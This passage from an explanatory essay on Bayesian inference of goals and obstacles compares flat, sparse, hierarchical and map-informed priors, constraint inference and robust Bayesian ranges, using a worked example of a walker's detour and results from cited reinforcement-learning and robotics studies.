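Suppose an action can lead to K next states with unknown probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>K</sub>. The usual generic prior is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over such lists of probabilities. Its density is

f(p) ∝ Π<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>α<sub>k</sub> − 1</sup>

where the user chooses a positive number α<sub>k</sub> for each next state. If the observer then sees the action lead to state k on N<sub>k</sub> occasions, the likelihood is the product of the terms p<sub>k</sub><sup>N<sub>k</sub></sup>. Multiplying this by the prior gives another Dirichlet distribution, with α<sub>k</sub> + N<sub>k</sub> in place of α<sub>k</sub>. The expected probability of next state k becomes

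(α<sub>k</sub> + N<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (α<sub>j</sub> + N<sub>j</sub>)

so α<sub>k</sub> has the same effect on this estimate as α<sub>k</sub> extra transitions seen before the record began. If every α<sub>k</sub> is equal to δ, this is the count estimate that two-stage methods use.

*Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) calls the Dirichlet a natural choice because its posterior is easy to maintain and users can encode any prior knowledge in its parameters.

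A *symmetric* Dirichlet has the same parameter α, its concentration, for every next state. When α = 1, the exponent is zero and the density is constant, which is the flat prior. An α above 1 favours lists in which all next states are about equally likely. An α below 1 favours lists that put most of the probability on a few next states, which is one way to write a sparse prior. In the limit as α approaches 0, the action always leads to a single next state, which is equally likely to be any of the K.

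The table shows how the concentration affects learning about an action with five possible next states. The action leads to the intended state every time the observer sees it. Each entry is the observer's expected probability that the next attempt will succeed.

| Concentration α | No attempts seen | One success | Ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 (flat) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
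| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before any data, each of the K outcomes has an expected probability of 1/K, whatever the concentration. A program that plans using only expected probabilities therefore behaves the same under a flat prior and a sparse one until it observes a transition.

### How the priors performed in reinforcement learning

These priors come from Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which a program must learn to act well in an environment whose dynamics it does not know. Earlier programs usually estimated one transition model and acted as though it were correct. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) instead kept a posterior over models, with essentially the same amount of computation, and used its spread to decide when an unfamiliar action was worth trying. They gave each state-action pair its own independent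 prior, which splits the learning problem into many small ones.

They also saw that with an ordinary Dirichlet, a program may need many examples to learn that most states are out of reach when there are many states, even though an action in most environments can lead to only a few. They therefore offered a sparse alternative, which Friedman had developed with Yoram Singer. This prior assigns probabilities to the *number* of possible next states, treats all sets of a given size as equally likely, and puts a symmetric Dirichlet on the states in the set. For each next state that has already occurred, it takes the probability predicted by a Dirichlet over only the observed states and multiplies it by a factor C. It divides the remaining probability, 1 − C, equally among the states that have not occurred.

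Dearden and colleagues tested their programs in mazes with 18 and 56 states, where a move succeeded with probability 0.9. The program earned 1 point for each flag it delivered and lost 10 for entering a trap. In the smaller maze, nearly all the Bayesian programs did better on average over ten runs than a standard method that kept a single estimate, mainly because they were more careful around the trap. But the program with the sparse prior also used a different sampling method from those with Dirichlet priors, so these results don't show which prior was better.

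Later researchers varied only the prior. They often used a chain of five states in which one action moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. The large reward is at the far end, and with probability 0.2 the two actions swap their effects. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) and *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) reported results for three priors. The first assumes that the program knows everything except a single slip rate, the second allows a separate slip rate for each action, and the third is an independent Dirichlet for every state and action. The scores are averages over 500 runs of 1,000 steps, with standard errors of about 20 to 50. The best possible policy scores 3,677.

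| Method | One slip rate | Slip rate per action | Independent Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with the average model | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| BEETLE (plans for its own future learning) | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| BOSS (acts on the most favourable of several sampled models) | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| Bonus for uncertain actions | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |

Every method did worse with the independent Dirichlet, but the best lost only about 5%. Asmuth and colleagues attribute BEETLE's collapse to the larger number of unknowns, which made it hard for the program to finish its planning. A generic prior is therefore reasonable on a small task if the program explores well.

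The chain results give less support to the idea that a shared prior makes studies comparable. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, also planned with the average model under an independent Dirichlet. Their score, converted to the same scale, was 2,302, compared with 3,078 in the table. Implementation details evidently made more difference here than the choice of prior did for the best method.

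The number of next states a prior allows can matter far more. In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) compared two Dirichlet priors that put a parameter of 1 on each next state they allowed. One allowed only the next states that could occur, and the other allowed every state in the environment. On a chain task like the one above, a simple method that mostly follows its current model scored 40.6 with the restricted prior and 37.7 with the unrestricted one. On a 5×5 grid, its score fell from 6.90 to 0.63. The best method's score there fell from 7.03 to 1.09, and random moves scored about 0.2.

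The flat prior did badly mostly because it learns slowly from each observed move. On the grid, a move either succeeds or leaves the program where it is. Under the restricted prior, which allows only these two outcomes, one success raises the expected probability of another to 2/3. Under the flat prior, which allows 25 possible next states, one success raises it only to 2/26, or 0.08, and ten successes in a row raise it only to 0.31. The comparison favours the restricted prior, because Castronovo and colleagues drew the test environments from it, but the flat prior still failed badly on a grid of only 25 cells.

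Independent priors also have a drawback, because nothing the program learns in one state helps it in another. In *Approaching Bayes-optimalilty using Monte-Carlo tree search*, Asmuth and Littman (2011) tested a program that had to paint and polish cans. They compared an independent Dirichlet prior with one under which an action affects every can in the same way. The two priors are identical for one can. With two cans, the shared prior did better over 40 runs. With four, the program needed about ten trials to find a good policy using the shared prior, and could not find one in a reasonable time using the independent Dirichlet. In *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, Alt, Šošić and Koeppl (2019) had a program estimate the dynamics of a grid of 100 cells after moving around it at random. A prior that made nearby cells behave alike gave much more accurate estimates than an independent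 Dirichlet. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the drawback of such structure is that someone may have to decide by hand which states belong together.

All these experiments measured how well a program learned to act or to predict transitions, not whether an observer inferred the right goal. The difference matters because an observer of someone else's behaviour can't try actions whose effects are uncertain, whereas a learning program can, and one success starts to correct a bad prior.

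### Neither prior is neutral about obstacles

In the detour example, a step towards the avoided cell could end in any of five places: that cell, one of the three other neighbouring cells, or the starting cell. A Dirichlet prior gives a distribution over the chance p that the step succeeds, but the example uses a single probability b that the cell is blocked. We can get b from the prior by counting the cell as blocked when p is below 1/2.

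Under the flat prior, the probability that p exceeds any value x is (1 − x)<sup>4</sup>. Therefore

b = 1 − (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.9375

In the sparse limit, the step always leads to the same place, which is equally likely to be any of the five, so b = 0.8. For the explicitly sparse prior, if the number of possible next states is equally likely to be anything from one to five, with a flat Dirichlet over those states, then b is about 0.86. With these values, the formula P(disliked | one detour) = 0.9 / (1 + 0.8b) gives the following results. The last column is the factor by which the detour multiplies the odds that the walker dislikes the cell.

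| Prior over the untried step | b | Probability of dislike after one detour | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell known to be open | 0 | 0.900 | × 9 |
| Sparse limit | 0.80 | 0.549 | × 1.22 |
| Explicitly sparse, set size unknown | 0.86 | 0.534 | × 1.14 |
| Flat | 0.94 | 0.514 | × 1.06 |

The probability of dislike was 0.5 to begin with, so an observer with any of these generic priors learns almost nothing from the detour. This is because the priors are symmetric. Ties aside, at most one of the five next states can have a better than even chance. A symmetric prior makes each of the five equally likely to be that state, so the probability that it is the avoided cell is at most 1/5. Therefore b is at least 0.8 under every symmetric prior over five next states, and the probability of dislike cannot rise above 0.549. The sparse limit reaches this maximum. With 25 possible next states,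 the maximum drops to 0.509.

An observer who has no idea where a step leads will think it probably doesn't lead where the walker wants to go. That is enough to explain the detour without assuming the walker dislikes anything, an effect statisticians call *explaining away*. The prior gives every next state the same probability, but a cell is open only if the step leads to one particular next state, so the prior makes an open cell unlikely.

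The result depends little on the cut-off at 1/2. One could object to that cut-off because a step that succeeds 40% of the time is hardly a wall, so suppose the value of going through rises linearly with the chance of success, from the value the example assigns to a blocked cell to the value it assigns to an open one. A walker who doesn't mind the cell then takes the detour with probability 1 / (1 + 9<sup>2p − 1</sup>), which falls smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1 as p goes from 0 to 1. Averaged over the flat prior, this probability is 0.77, and the probability of dislike after one detour is 0.54. The sparse limit still gives 0.549, because there p is always 0 or 1. The two priors now nearly agree, and under both, the chance that the cell is blocked still explains away most of the evidence of dislike.

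The two priors give different results once anyone tries the step. If the observer sees another person walk into the cell once, then in the sparse limit b falls to 0, and a detour by the original walker raises the probability of dislike to 0.90. Under the flat prior b falls only to 0.81, and the same detour gives 0.55. This quick learning is the best argument for sparsity. Sorg and colleagues make this point formally for worlds in which each action always has the same result, where a program whose prior includes that fact needs to try each action only once in each state. If people sometimes slip on the floor, however, an observer using the sparse limit will infer far too much from one success. Both priors are also independent across cells, so watching people cross the rest of the floor all day would not change b for the cell that everyone avoids.

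A flat prior can hinder an agent as well as an observer. In *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, Waldeck (2026) gave simulated planners a choice between a gamble that reached the goal half the time and a longer, safe route through doors whose effects they had to learn. The flat prior spread the predicted result of opening a door over all 20 cells, so the expected chance of reaching the goal through the doors was only 0.265. A planner that pursued the goal without valuing information took the gamble in all 300 episodes and reached the goal in about 146 of them. It never opened a door, so its beliefs about the doors did not change. A planner that also valued learning took the safe route from the start and reached the goal every time. An observer who assumed that the gambling planner understood the doors would have to conclude that it disliked them.

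### Restricting, centring and checking the prior

People who use generic priors have good answers to this, though each answer brings in knowledge that the flat prior left out.

Both priors can be restricted to certain next states. If a step towards the cell either succeeds or leaves the walker in place, the flat prior and the sparse limit both give b = 0.5, and one detour raises the probability of dislike to 0.64. The prior that worked well on the grid of Castronovo and colleagues was restricted in this way. The restriction assumes that the observer knows the layout of the floor and the ways in which a step can fail. It also permanently rules out every other outcome. If the parameter for sliding sideways is zero, the probability of sliding stays at zero however many slides are observed. The result also depends on which outcomes are listed. Leaving out "stays in place" assumes that every cell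 is open, while including it on equal terms gives each untried step a 0.5 probability of being blocked.

The observer could instead centre the prior on the intended move, for example by giving the avoided cell a parameter of 4 and each of the other four places 1/4. The parameters still add up to 5, as under the flat prior, but the expected chance of success is now 0.8 instead of 0.2. The probability that the cell is blocked becomes (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.0625, and after one detour the probability of dislike is 0.86. This reverses the result under the flat prior, although the data and the total weight of the prior are the same.

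Centring the prior assumes that most moves have their intended effect. That is plausible for walking, but less so for medical treatment, where it may be unclear which next state is the intended one. An observer using this prior also treats a solid wall as almost impossible, because the prior probability that a step succeeds less than 5% of the time is about 6 in a million. A single Dirichlet is poorly suited to a floor where most steps nearly always work and a few never do.

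The remaining reply is to work out what a prior predicts before using it. Waldeck did this with the doors, calculating the 0.265 and choosing odds at which a planner without curiosity should prefer the gamble. For the floor, the flat prior predicts that about 94 of every 100 untried steps are blocked, which is absurd to anyone who has been in a building. It also predicts that a randomly chosen walker will make the detour 88% of the time, when half of all walkers dislike the cell.

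The check takes little effort and would catch the worst mistakes, but it works only if the observer already has some idea of how often steps are blocked or how often people go round. If the observer thinks about 5 in 100 steps are blocked, they can simply set b to 0.05, and one detour then gives a 0.87 probability of dislike.

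## The case for hierarchical and obstacle-informed priors

An observer who sets b to 0.05 needs some reason to think that about 5 steps in 100 are blocked. That reason may come from other cells on the same floor, other buildings, or a map of the walls. People who favour informed priors argue that observers nearly always have such knowledge. Leaving it out doesn't make the inference neutral, as the flat prior's bias towards blocked cells shows.

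*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) proves that when the prior matches the process that generates environments, the Bayesian estimate of the transition probabilities leaves the least information missing on average. This result supports using a prior that reflects how often real steps are blocked, rather than one chosen only for convenience.

### Learning the obstacle rate from other cells

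A *hierarchical prior* treats the rate of obstacles as one more unknown. Let θ be the share of cells on this kind of floor that are blocked. The observer starts with a prior over θ, assumes that each cell is blocked with probability θ independently of the others, and then inspects some cells. If B of the N inspected cells turn out to be blocked, the posterior density of θ under a uniform prior is proportional to

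θ<sup>B</sup> (1 − θ)<sup>N − B</sup>

The probability that the next cell is blocked is the mean of this distribution:

b = (B + 1) / (N + 2)

Suppose the observer has checked 20 other cells and found 2 of them blocked. Then b = 3/22 = 0.136, and a detour around the avoided cell gives

P(disliked | one detour) = 0.9 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.136) = 0.811

The uniform prior over θ does much less damage than the similar-looking flat prior over next states, because all the cells share θ and so every inspected cell helps to correct it. Before any inspection, b is 0.5, and one detour gives a 0.64 probability of dislike. After the same 20 cells, a different starting prior with peaks near 0 and 1 (a beta distribution with both parameters at 1/2) would have given b = 0.119 and a probability of dislike of 0.82 instead of 0.81. Ten times as many cells with the same share blocked would raise that probability only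 to 0.83, so most of the benefit comes from the first few cells.

Robots already learn obstacle rates in roughly this way for their own use. *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments* (2019) describes a robot that represents a building as a set of places joined by passages, and records which passages it finds blocked. Blockages in such buildings follow repeating spatial patterns, so the robot can use what it has found in some passages to predict blockages in others, and take that risk into account when planning its route. An observer of people in the same building could use those predictions as values of b.

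Cells may also come in kinds with different obstacle rates, and the observer may not know the kinds in advance. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, used a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, which lets the program learn the groups along with the rates. After n items, the next one joins an existing group of size n<sub>k</sub> with probability n<sub>k</sub> / (n + α), or starts a new group with probability α / (n + α). Items in the same group share their probabilities, and the program also learns α from the data.

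Their main test used records of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour. Taking one mushroom at a time, the program chose whether to eat it, gaining 5 points if it was edible and losing 15 if it was poisonous. Since 51.8% were edible, eating at random would lose about 4.6 points per mushroom, while ignoring them all would score zero. Starting with no data, the program made a positive return, even though the mushrooms had not come from anything like the process its prior described. So a hierarchical prior can help without being true. The planner mattered too, since a simpler one with the same prior did worse. The task also involved learning to act rather than inferring someone's goals.

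### Adding a map

A hierarchical prior gives every cell in a group the same b. An *obstacle-informed prior* can give each cell its own b, based on a floor plan, a camera or known limits on how things move. If the plan shows a probable wall where the walker turned aside, the observer might set b = 0.9, and the probability of dislike after one detour is 0.523. If the plan shows a clear cell there, the observer might set b = 0.02, and the probability after the same detour is 0.886.

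The observer can calculate these values from the obstacle rate and the plan's error rates. Under the hierarchical estimate, the odds that a cell is blocked are 3 to 19. Suppose comparisons with other floors show that plans of this type mark 87% of blocked cells and wrongly mark 1.5% of open ones. A mark then multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.015 = 58, which gives b = 0.90. The absence of a mark multiplies them by 0.13/0.985, which gives b = 0.02. The two kinds of informed prior therefore work well together, because the hierarchical prior supplies the base rate and the obstacle-informed prior adds evidence about a particular cell.

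A prior that encodes physical limits can rule out some transitions, such as diagonal moves in the gridworld models of Wei and colleagues.

No published study seems to have tested all the main priors on a single goal-inference task, but we can compare them arithmetically using the detour example. Every row of the table uses the same walker, the same single detour and the same prior of 0.5 on dislike.

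| Prior | What it draws on | b | Probability of dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, five next states | Nothing beyond the list of next states | 0.94 | 0.514 |
| Map shows a probable wall | A floor plan and its error rates | 0.90 | 0.523 |
| Sparse, set size unknown | Actions have few results | 0.86 | 0.534 |
| Sparse limit | Each action has one result | 0.80 | 0.549 |
| Transition counts, cell never tried | The constant δ, a symmetric prior | 0.80 or more | 0.549 or less |
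| Flat, two next states | A step either works or fails | 0.50 | 0.643 |
| Hierarchical | 2 of 20 other cells blocked | 0.14 | 0.811 |
| Centred on the intended move | Most steps work | 0.06 | 0.857 |
| Map shows a clear cell | A floor plan and its error rates | 0.02 | 0.886 |

The flat prior and the map with a wall give almost the same answer, but an observer should trust the one based on the map much more. The map gives grounds for thinking that this particular cell is blocked, whereas the flat prior would have given the same answer for any cell on the floor, including the ones people cross all day.

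Maps make a similar difference in more realistic models. Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, simulated a drone flying near an enclosure and inferred its destination from the first part of its path. They modelled the drone with a path planner of the kind used in robotics, which grows a random tree of possible routes and then shortens the best one. When the enclosure had openings at the top and bottom, the inferred destinations lay outside it, because a drone heading inside would have taken the much shorter route through the bottom. When the researchers closed the bottom opening and reran the inference on the same observed path, a significant fraction of the inferred destinations lay inside. The program had the exact map in both cases.

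### Inferring obstacles from behaviour

Besides using a map to help infer goals, an observer can use behaviour to help fill in the map. Several groups have done this, each fixing part of the problem and inferring the rest.

In an appendix, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested whether a program could infer an obstacle that an agent believed in. A wall divided a square map into left and right halves, with a passage above it and another below. They assumed that the agent believed in one further wall, and the program had to infer that wall's position, angle and length along with the agent's destination. In the simulated data, the agent started on the right, went through the lower passage and stopped in the upper left corner. The upper passage would have been shorter, so the program inferred that the agent believed something was blocking it. The inferred walls differed in detail, but all of them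 closed the upper route.

The model could in principle infer the goal and the believed wall together, but in this run the agent had reached its destination and stopped, so the goal was already known. The planner and the known parts of the map were also fixed. The planner minimised only distance, which ruled out the possibility that the agent disliked the upper passage.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used real people and handled preferences more carefully by learning them before adding an obstacle. They inferred a reward function from people walking across an empty space, then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. They kept the reward function fixed and used a program to search for cells to treat as closed.

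The program models the probability of a path as exp(R(path)) / Z, where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Closing a cell removes every path through it from Z, which makes the remaining paths more probable. If a share m of trips on the empty floor would have gone through the cell, closing it multiplies the probability of each observed detour by 1 / (1 − m). Each detour becomes ten times as probable when m = 0.9 but only about 1% more probable when m = 0.01, so the data provide little evidence about whether a cell that few people would have used is open. The program is not allowed to close a cell that any volunteer walked through. It closes the cell with the largest m first, recalculates, and stops when another closure would improve the fit by less than a set amount.

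On the volunteers' paths, the program correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It left some of the obstacle's cells open, because the ones it had closed already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also closed three cells that were clear. Scobee and Sastry assumed that all candidate constraints were equally probable in advance, but noticed that without a further restriction, the best fit would always close everything nobody had used. Considering one closure at a time and stopping early prevents this. The stopping rule acts as a prior that obstacles are few, although it is not expressed as a probability.

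This design handles the detour problem well when it is available, because it separates the two explanations in time. Someone who disliked the cell all along would have avoided it when the floor was empty, and the first stage would have included that dislike in the reward function. But the second stage attributes every change to a new constraint. If a dog falls asleep on the floor between the two stages, the program will infer an obstacle even if people could easily step over it.

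Driving is a harder case because the observer has to infer the other driver's goal and a hidden object at once. In *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021) describe a car that stops and leaves a gap in front of it. An automated vehicle waiting to join the road might infer that the driver is letting it in. But the driver may want to turn across the road and be waiting for an oncoming car that a building hides from the automated vehicle. A goal-inference program that doesn't consider hidden cars will count the stop as evidence against turning, even though a driver who wanted to turn would stop for the oncoming car.

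Their algorithm, GOFI (Goal and Occluded Factor Inference), considers every combination of a goal g and an arrangement z of hidden objects. It computes the cost c\*(g,z) of the best route from where the car was first seen, and the cost c<sup>+</sup>(g,z) of what the car has done so far followed by the best way to finish. The combination then has posterior probability

P(g, z | behaviour) ∝ exp(β(c\*(g,z) − c<sup>+</sup>(g,z))) × p(g) × p(z)

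where β sets how closely the driver is assumed to follow the best route. A pause costs time under most combinations, which lowers their probability, but costs nothing extra if the driver has to wait for a hidden car.

The prior p(z) affects the inferred goal as well as the inferred object. Suppose a driver is equally likely to want to turn or to go straight on. The driver always pauses if they want to turn and a hidden car is coming, and otherwise pauses with probability 0.05. If the prior probability of a hidden car is 0.01, a pause raises the probability that the driver wants to turn from 0.5 to only 0.54. With a prior of 0.1 it rises to 0.74, and with a prior of 0.5 it rises to 0.91.

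Hanna and colleagues used 0.1 throughout, because a higher value could make the automated vehicle too cautious. They tested GOFI in four simulated road scenes, each with one hidden person or vehicle and one visible car with two possible goals. In every scene, the probability GOFI assigned to something being hidden rose as it processed the visible car's movements. A version that did not account for hidden objects gave the true goal a lower probability than GOFI did, and in one scene it inferred the wrong goal. GOFI also avoided collisions more often.

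When the researchers removed the hidden object from two of the scenes and gave the visible car its other goal, the order reversed. The version that ignored hidden objects inferred the goal most accurately, followed by GOFI and then a version that always assumed a hidden object. A prior that allows for obstacles should lose some accuracy on a clear road and gain some where something is hidden, so its value depends on how often each occurs. Hanna and colleagues note that priors can encode knowledge from traffic records or sensors. Such priors would be more defensible than a number chosen to keep the vehicle from driving too cautiously.

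In these experiments, GOFI was given the driver's cost function, both possible goals and the places where something might be hidden. The goals were destinations, which are easier to infer than dislikes because a driver who wants to turn eventually does, while a walker who dislikes a cell may always act as if the cell were blocked.

Other researchers have focused on what the agent knows. *What do you know?*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, assumes that a person is trying to reach a goal in an environment they only partly know, and infers from their route which parts they know. Its model assumes that people plan optimistically about the parts they don't know and revise the plan as they learn more. The model captured how people navigated in an online experiment. A route that looks wasteful to someone with the full map may make sense for a person who has just discovered a dead end.

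*Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2019) considers how an observer without a map can infer obstacles from the path of a robot or rescue worker who could see only part of the scene. Knuth and colleagues fix the demonstrator's destination and assume that the demonstrator always takes the shortest route through what they have seen so far. Even then, many arrangements of obstacles fit a single path, so Knuth and colleagues classify new routes as certainly unsafe or possibly safe, and need a prior over obstacles to assign probabilities to either group.

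None of these methods treats both the route preferences and the barriers as unknown. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark for whether machines can understand the behaviour of simple agents, includes a model that attempts something close to this. The model has to propose physical quantities such as gravity, friction and density, along with the agent's rewards and costs. To do this, it also relies heavily on prior knowledge, with a built-in understanding of physics and an assumption that an agent's goal is always an object.

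### Cells that are not comparable

The hierarchical estimate of 0.136 assumes that the avoided cell resembles the 20 inspected ones, and it can change if the observer treats only some of them as comparable. Suppose that both blocked cells were among the four inspected cells next to the avoided one, and that the other 16 were open. An observer who uses only the nearby cells gets b = 3/6 = 0.5, and one detour gives a 0.64 probability of dislike. If the avoided cell had been among the 16 open cells instead, the same method would have given b = 1/18 and a probability of 0.86.

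The usual reply is to infer the groups from the data. With a uniform prior on each rate, the pattern of blocked and open cells is 7.8 times as probable if the nearby and distant cells have separate rates as if all 20 share one. An observer who gives the two possibilities equal prior weight and averages over them gets b = 0.46 and a 0.66 probability of dislike. This is better than picking a grouping by eye, but it works only if the observer had these groups in mind before looking at the cells, since anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 20 cells will find one that separates the blocked ones.

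The estimate of b also depends on how the observer learned about the 20 cells. If they learned about each cell by watching a passer-by try it, the record will contain too few blocked cells, because people who know the floor rarely walk towards a barrier. In the detour example, a walker steps towards a blocked cell with probability 0.1 and towards an open one with probability 0.5 on average, since half of all walkers dislike it. A blocked cell is therefore one-fifth as likely to enter the record. After correcting for this, a record of 2 blocked and 18 open cells suggests a true ratio of 10 to 18, or b = 0.36, which lowers the probability of dislike from 0.81 to 0.70.

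An observer can correct for this, as here, or avoid it by inspecting cells chosen at random. The correction uses the same model of choice as the inference about dislike, so a mistake in that model affects the answer twice. Random inspection is safer if someone can get onto the floor.

### Wrong maps, and maps the agent hasn't seen

Maps go out of date. If a map shows a clear cell where a cabinet has stood since last week, the observer will report a 0.886 probability of dislike, even though the detour is no evidence of the walker's tastes.

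An observer who allows for errors in the map can recover from this by watching other people. Suppose that different walkers' dislikes are independent and all the walkers know the floor. Each goes round a blocked cell with probability 0.9 and round an open one with probability 0.5, so each new walker who makes the detour multiplies the odds that the cell is blocked by 1.8. If the first ten walkers all make the detour, the probability that the cell is blocked rises from 0.02 to 0.88, and the probability that the first walker dislikes it falls from 0.886 to 0.55. Hanna and colleagues propose the same procedure for traffic, using what one car's behaviour reveals about hidden objects as the prior when interpreting the next car. An observer who had set b to exactly zero would still put the probability that the first walker dislikes the cell at 0.90, however many others went round it. It is therefore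 unwise to assign a probability of 0 or 1 in a map unless physics guarantees it.

An accurate map can also mislead the observer if the walker hasn't seen it. Suppose the observer can see on camera that the cell is open, but it was closed until yesterday and a quarter of the people in the building don't know it has opened. The value of b for predicting behaviour is then 0.25, and one detour gives 0.75 instead of the 0.90 the observer would get from the camera alone. Better sensors don't help, because they measure the floor and not what people believe about it.

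The reply is to put the prior on the agent's map and use the true map as evidence about the agent's. Researchers have made some progress on this in robotics and psychology. Alali, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Learning of Human Perception in Uncertain Environments*, listed the possible layouts of a partly known environment and used a person's movements to compute a posterior over those layouts. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, had a robot use its own observations to estimate what a person believed about their surroundings. Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021) inferred what each player in a Minecraft search-and-rescue task had known by comparing the players with simulated rational players who had more or less information.

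*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a program that infers an agent's goal, its beliefs and the true state of the environment together. Inferring beliefs and the environment's state as well as the goal is more realistic, but each additional unknown needs its own prior. An assumption about how often people have an outdated map, for example, may be harder to check than the map itself.

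### Barriers, rules and preferences

Some barriers aren't physical. The walker may have gone round the cell because of a "keep off" sign, and it isn't obvious whether the observer should model the sign's effect in the dynamics or in the reward function.

Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as behaviour that is either infeasible or prohibited. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Formally, a constraint removes an action from those available. A Boltzmann-rational agent would behave identically if the action remained available with a reward of minus infinity, since its probability would then be zero. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is bound by a rule they never break or has an unlimited dislike of breaking it.

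Whether a limit is physical, a rule or a preference matters when someone uses the inference. A more powerful engine would remove the driver's acceleration limit but not the speed limit. An automated car that copied the driver would therefore be right to accelerate faster than the driver did, but wrong to break the speed limit. In the floor example, a wall stops everyone, a sign stops only people who respect it, and a dislike of wet shoes may not matter to a robot with wheels.

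One way to separate constraints from preferences is to observe people with different aims. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers constraints that all the experts share and preferences specific to each expert. The same reasoning showed that the map was faulty, since detours by ten people pointed to something about the cell and not to ten separate dislikes. It has the same weakness here, because everyone may dislike a wet cell, and a shared dislike looks exactly like a shared constraint. The opposite error can occur when some people ignore a rule. If a single person walked past the sign, Scobee and Sastry's method would reject the constraint altogether.

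When a learned constraint carries over to a new task, that is only weak evidence that it is a constraint rather than a strong preference. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) reports that a robot that had learned to avoid four cups could still do so after the start and the target moved. This is useful in practice, but a strong preference against touching cups would have carried over just as well.

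The observer can learn more when the stakes change. Suppose the walker is late for a train, and the hurry adds 6.6 to the advantage of going straight through. For a walker who merely dislikes an open cell, the detour was ahead by 2.2 and is now behind by 4.4, so its probability drops from 0.9 to about 0.01. A wall would still stop the same walker, and so would a rule they never break. The observer can therefore rule out an ordinary dislike if the walker still takes the detour, but to tell a rule from a wall, they have to look for a sign, ask the walker, or find someone who doesn't care about the rule.

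The observer doesn't always need to distinguish a rule from a barrier. Both give the same prediction about whether the walker will cross once the sign and the cabinet are gone, so the observer can include both in b. But to predict what the walker will do when the sign is still there and nobody is watching, the observer needs a separate probability for each, and a floor plan supplies only the barrier's.

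## The case for reporting a range over many priors

The observer who inspected 20 cells and found 2 of them blocked estimated b as 3/22, or 0.136. A slightly different starting prior, or a different view of which cells are comparable, would have given another number, such as 0.12 or 0.2. Supporters of *robust Bayes* regard this as normal. They argue that people's knowledge rarely fixes a single prior, so an observer should state a set of priors that all fit what they know, update each one by Bayes' theorem and report the range of conclusions, called the *posterior range*. For example, an observer who can say only that b is between 0.10 and 0.25 would report that the probability of dislike after one detour is between 0.75 and 0.83.

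Economists face the same problem. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) discusses an earlier study that needed a prior for how strongly labour supply responds to wages. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 2.2, so the study used a Student's t distribution with 90% of its probability in that interval. The estimates support the interval, but they give no reason to prefer that distribution to others that also put 90% of their probability there.

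The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that people find it easier to state a set of priors than a single one, according to the survey *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021). James Berger, who developed robust Bayesian analysis from the 1980s, defines it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Peter Walley made a more radical case. According to *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998), he showed that people don't need to be able to make arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities to be *coherent*, which roughly means that they will not accept a combination of bets that is sure to lose. This counters a common argument for precise probabilities, that people without them will be incoherent.

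Berger's and Walley's views also differ on which priors belong in the set. On Berger's view, each prior should be one a sensible person could hold, so an observer would leave out the flat prior's b = 0.94. On Walley's view, only the set as a whole has to be reasonable. It may contain priors that nobody would defend individually, as long as its highest and lowest probabilities describe what the observer knows.

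### Local and global sensitivity

*Local sensitivity* is the rate at which a conclusion changes as one moves away from a particular prior. In the detour example it is a derivative:

d/db [0.9 / (1 + 0.8b)] = −0.72 / (1 + 0.8b)<sup>2</sup>

At b = 3/22, this derivative is about −0.59, so raising b by 0.01 lowers the probability of dislike by about 0.006. *Global sensitivity* is the difference between the highest and lowest values the conclusion takes across a set of priors.

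The derivative is accurate for small changes in b. If b rises from 0.136 to 0.223, the derivative predicts that the probability of dislike will fall to 0.761, and the exact figure is 0.764. But if b rises to the flat prior's 0.94, the derivative predicts 0.34, while the exact figure is 0.51. A value of 0.34 is impossible because a detour is never less likely from a walker who dislikes the cell than from one who doesn't. An observer who is very unsure about b therefore needs the range.

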